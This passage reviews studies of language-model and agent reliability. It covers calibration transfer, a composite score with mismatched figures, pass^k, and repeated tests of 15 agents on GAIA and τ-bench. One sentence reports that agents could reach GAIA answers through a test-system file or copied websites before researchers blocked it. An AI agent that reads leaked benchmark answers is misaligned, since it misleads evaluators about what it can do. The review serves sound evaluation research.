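The transferred predictor beat the uncorrected confidence in 11 of 12 cases. This is a low standard, because the uncorrected confidence did worse on every set than a constant forecast of the model's average accuracy. The transferred predictor beat that constant forecast in only seven cases. All five failures involve PopQA, where the model got 21% of the answers right, compared with 62% to 83% elsewhere. A correction learned on PopQA predicts that most answers are wrong. The constant forecast requires some labels from the new set, but estimating accuracy roughly takes far fewer labels than learning a full correction.

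Groups based on reasoning transferred better between question sets than groups based on topic. With labels from MMLU, the reasoning correction scored 0.245 on PopQA (lower is better), while the topic correction scored 0.468, which was worse than no correction. Reasoning groups alone also did better than both kinds together in 11 of the 12 transfers. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that topics from one question set may describe another poorly, while a sign of uncertainty in the reasoning means the same in both. They tested only one answering model, so the pattern may differ for others.

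### A composite score for ten open models

Salla and colleagues combine calibration, robustness and uncertainty in one number. They tested ten open models on five sets of questions and converted each result to a scale from 0 to 1:

- calibration C = 1 − ECE / (largest ECE among the models)
- robustness R = the share of accuracy that remains after typing errors, rewording and hostile word changes
- uncertainty U = (AUROC − 0.5) / 0.5, for separating right from wrong answers

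The composite score is the equally weighted average of the three. Mistral-8x22B scored highest, at 0.81, which the paper treats as high enough for use with minimal supervision.

Salla and colleagues report that weighting the three parts of the score differently left the top three and bottom three models in the same order. No weights could have changed first place or the last three places, because Mistral-8x22B has the best score on all three parts and the three smallest models rank eighth, ninth and tenth on each.

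In between, the ranking depends on the weights. Gemma 2 is sixth with equal weights but would be second if only uncertainty counted. Contrary to the paper's claim, giving calibration half the weight puts DeepSeek R1 second, ahead of Qwen3-235B (0.783 to 0.780). With the paper's robustness-focused weights, Mistral-8x22B falls to 0.79, below the 0.8 required for minimal supervision.

Calibration accounts for most of the differences between models, even though the parts have equal weights. The models' ECEs range only from 0.031 to 0.062, but the conversion spreads them from 0.91 to 0, while robustness covers a range of 0.27 and uncertainty 0.32. Calibration had almost no influence on the Plex average, so its influence depends heavily on the conversion.

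Some published figures also do not match the formulas. An ECE of 0.031 should give Mistral-8x22B a calibration score of 0.50, not 0.91. The three lowest-scoring models have totals above the average of their component scores. Mistral-7B, for example, should score 0.58 instead of 0.63, which would move it from "moderate" to "low" reliability. The ranking is therefore weak evidence for choosing a model.

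### Why one success rate is not enough

A classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same input, but an agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Testing an agent therefore involves repeating the same task.

Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks on a single attempt. Agent G always completes the same 80% and fails the rest. Agent H has an 80% chance of completing any task, independently on each attempt.

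| | Agent G | Agent H |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks completed at least once in five attempts | 80% | 99.97% |
| Tasks completed on all five attempts | 80% | 33% |

Agent H is better if someone can check its attempts and keep one that worked, but Agent G is better for unattended work because its operator can learn which tasks not to give it.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines pass^k as the probability that an agent succeeds at a task on all k attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass^k = p^k, although the paper notes that real attempts are often not independent. Across tasks with different values of p, the average of p^k can be as low as the average success rate raised to the power k, or as high as the average success rate itself. An agent with an average single-attempt success rate of 80% could therefore have an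 average pass^5 anywhere from 33% to 80%.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent completes them on every run, on some runs or never. It compares two versions of an agent by counting their successes on the same tasks. This shows an improvement from one success to two, even though the agent still fails sometimes.

### Repeated tests of 15 agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Predictability means calibration and the ability to separate successes from failures. Safety means limiting the harm from failures, and the paper leaves it out of the overall average because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. None of the four dimensions covers learning from a few examples.

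The paper tests models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. It uses 165 tasks from GAIA, which require an assistant to browse the web and work with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the paper uses the 26 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. In separate runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the format of the tools and their data.

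For a task with an observed success rate p̂, outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)². It is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed and half fail. The table uses data from Princeton's tracker and gives the range across the 15 agents, averaged over both benchmarks.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Share of accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
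| Share kept when formats change | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Share kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| AUROC, successes against failures | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Most agents handled tool failures well but were more sensitive to rewording. They tended to take similar kinds of actions each time, but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

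The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, had an AUROC of only 0.54, so its stated confidence hardly separated its successes from its failures. On τ-bench, withholding the least confident answers helped most agents no more than withholding answers at random. But the paper's AUROC formula gives no credit for ties in confidence, while the standard formula gives half credit. If the researchers' code follows the printed formula, the reported AUROC is too low for agents that often repeat a round number such as 95%.

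The agent with 16.7% accuracy still had an outcome consistency of 0.80, largely because it kept failing the same tasks. With only five runs, the measure is somewhat inflated, since an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would average 0.2 instead of 0. Consistency also varies with the tasks. On Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's overall consistency, which includes consistency in its actions and use of resources, was 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

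An earlier version of the measure mistakenly scored a task zero unless all five runs agreed. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's post about the study, *New Paper*, therefore reported lower scores of 30% to 75%, which are in effect the shares of tasks with five identical outcomes. The researchers also found that agents could access the answers to GAIA tasks in a file on the test system or on websites that hosted copies. They blocked this access before the final version.

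The main conclusion held after these corrections. Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The small improvement is more striking because some of the reliability measures should rise automatically with accuracy. For example, if an agent's chance of success on each task rises from 80% to 95%, its true outcome consistency rises from 0.36 to 0.81. The evidence is limited to two benchmarks, one of them very small, and one agent program for each.

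Rabanser and colleagues discuss why they might be wrong. If the current trend continued linearly, agents would become fully reliable in about three years, but the researchers expect each further tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last. Very high accuracy could also make it unimportant what kind of failures remain, though the researchers think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for unattended, high-stakes work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can still be useful to a person who checks its work.

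*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes reporting each measure separately and setting a minimum for each before testing. Verifying that an agent meets a high minimum requires many attempts. A tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails on fewer than one attempt in 1,000.
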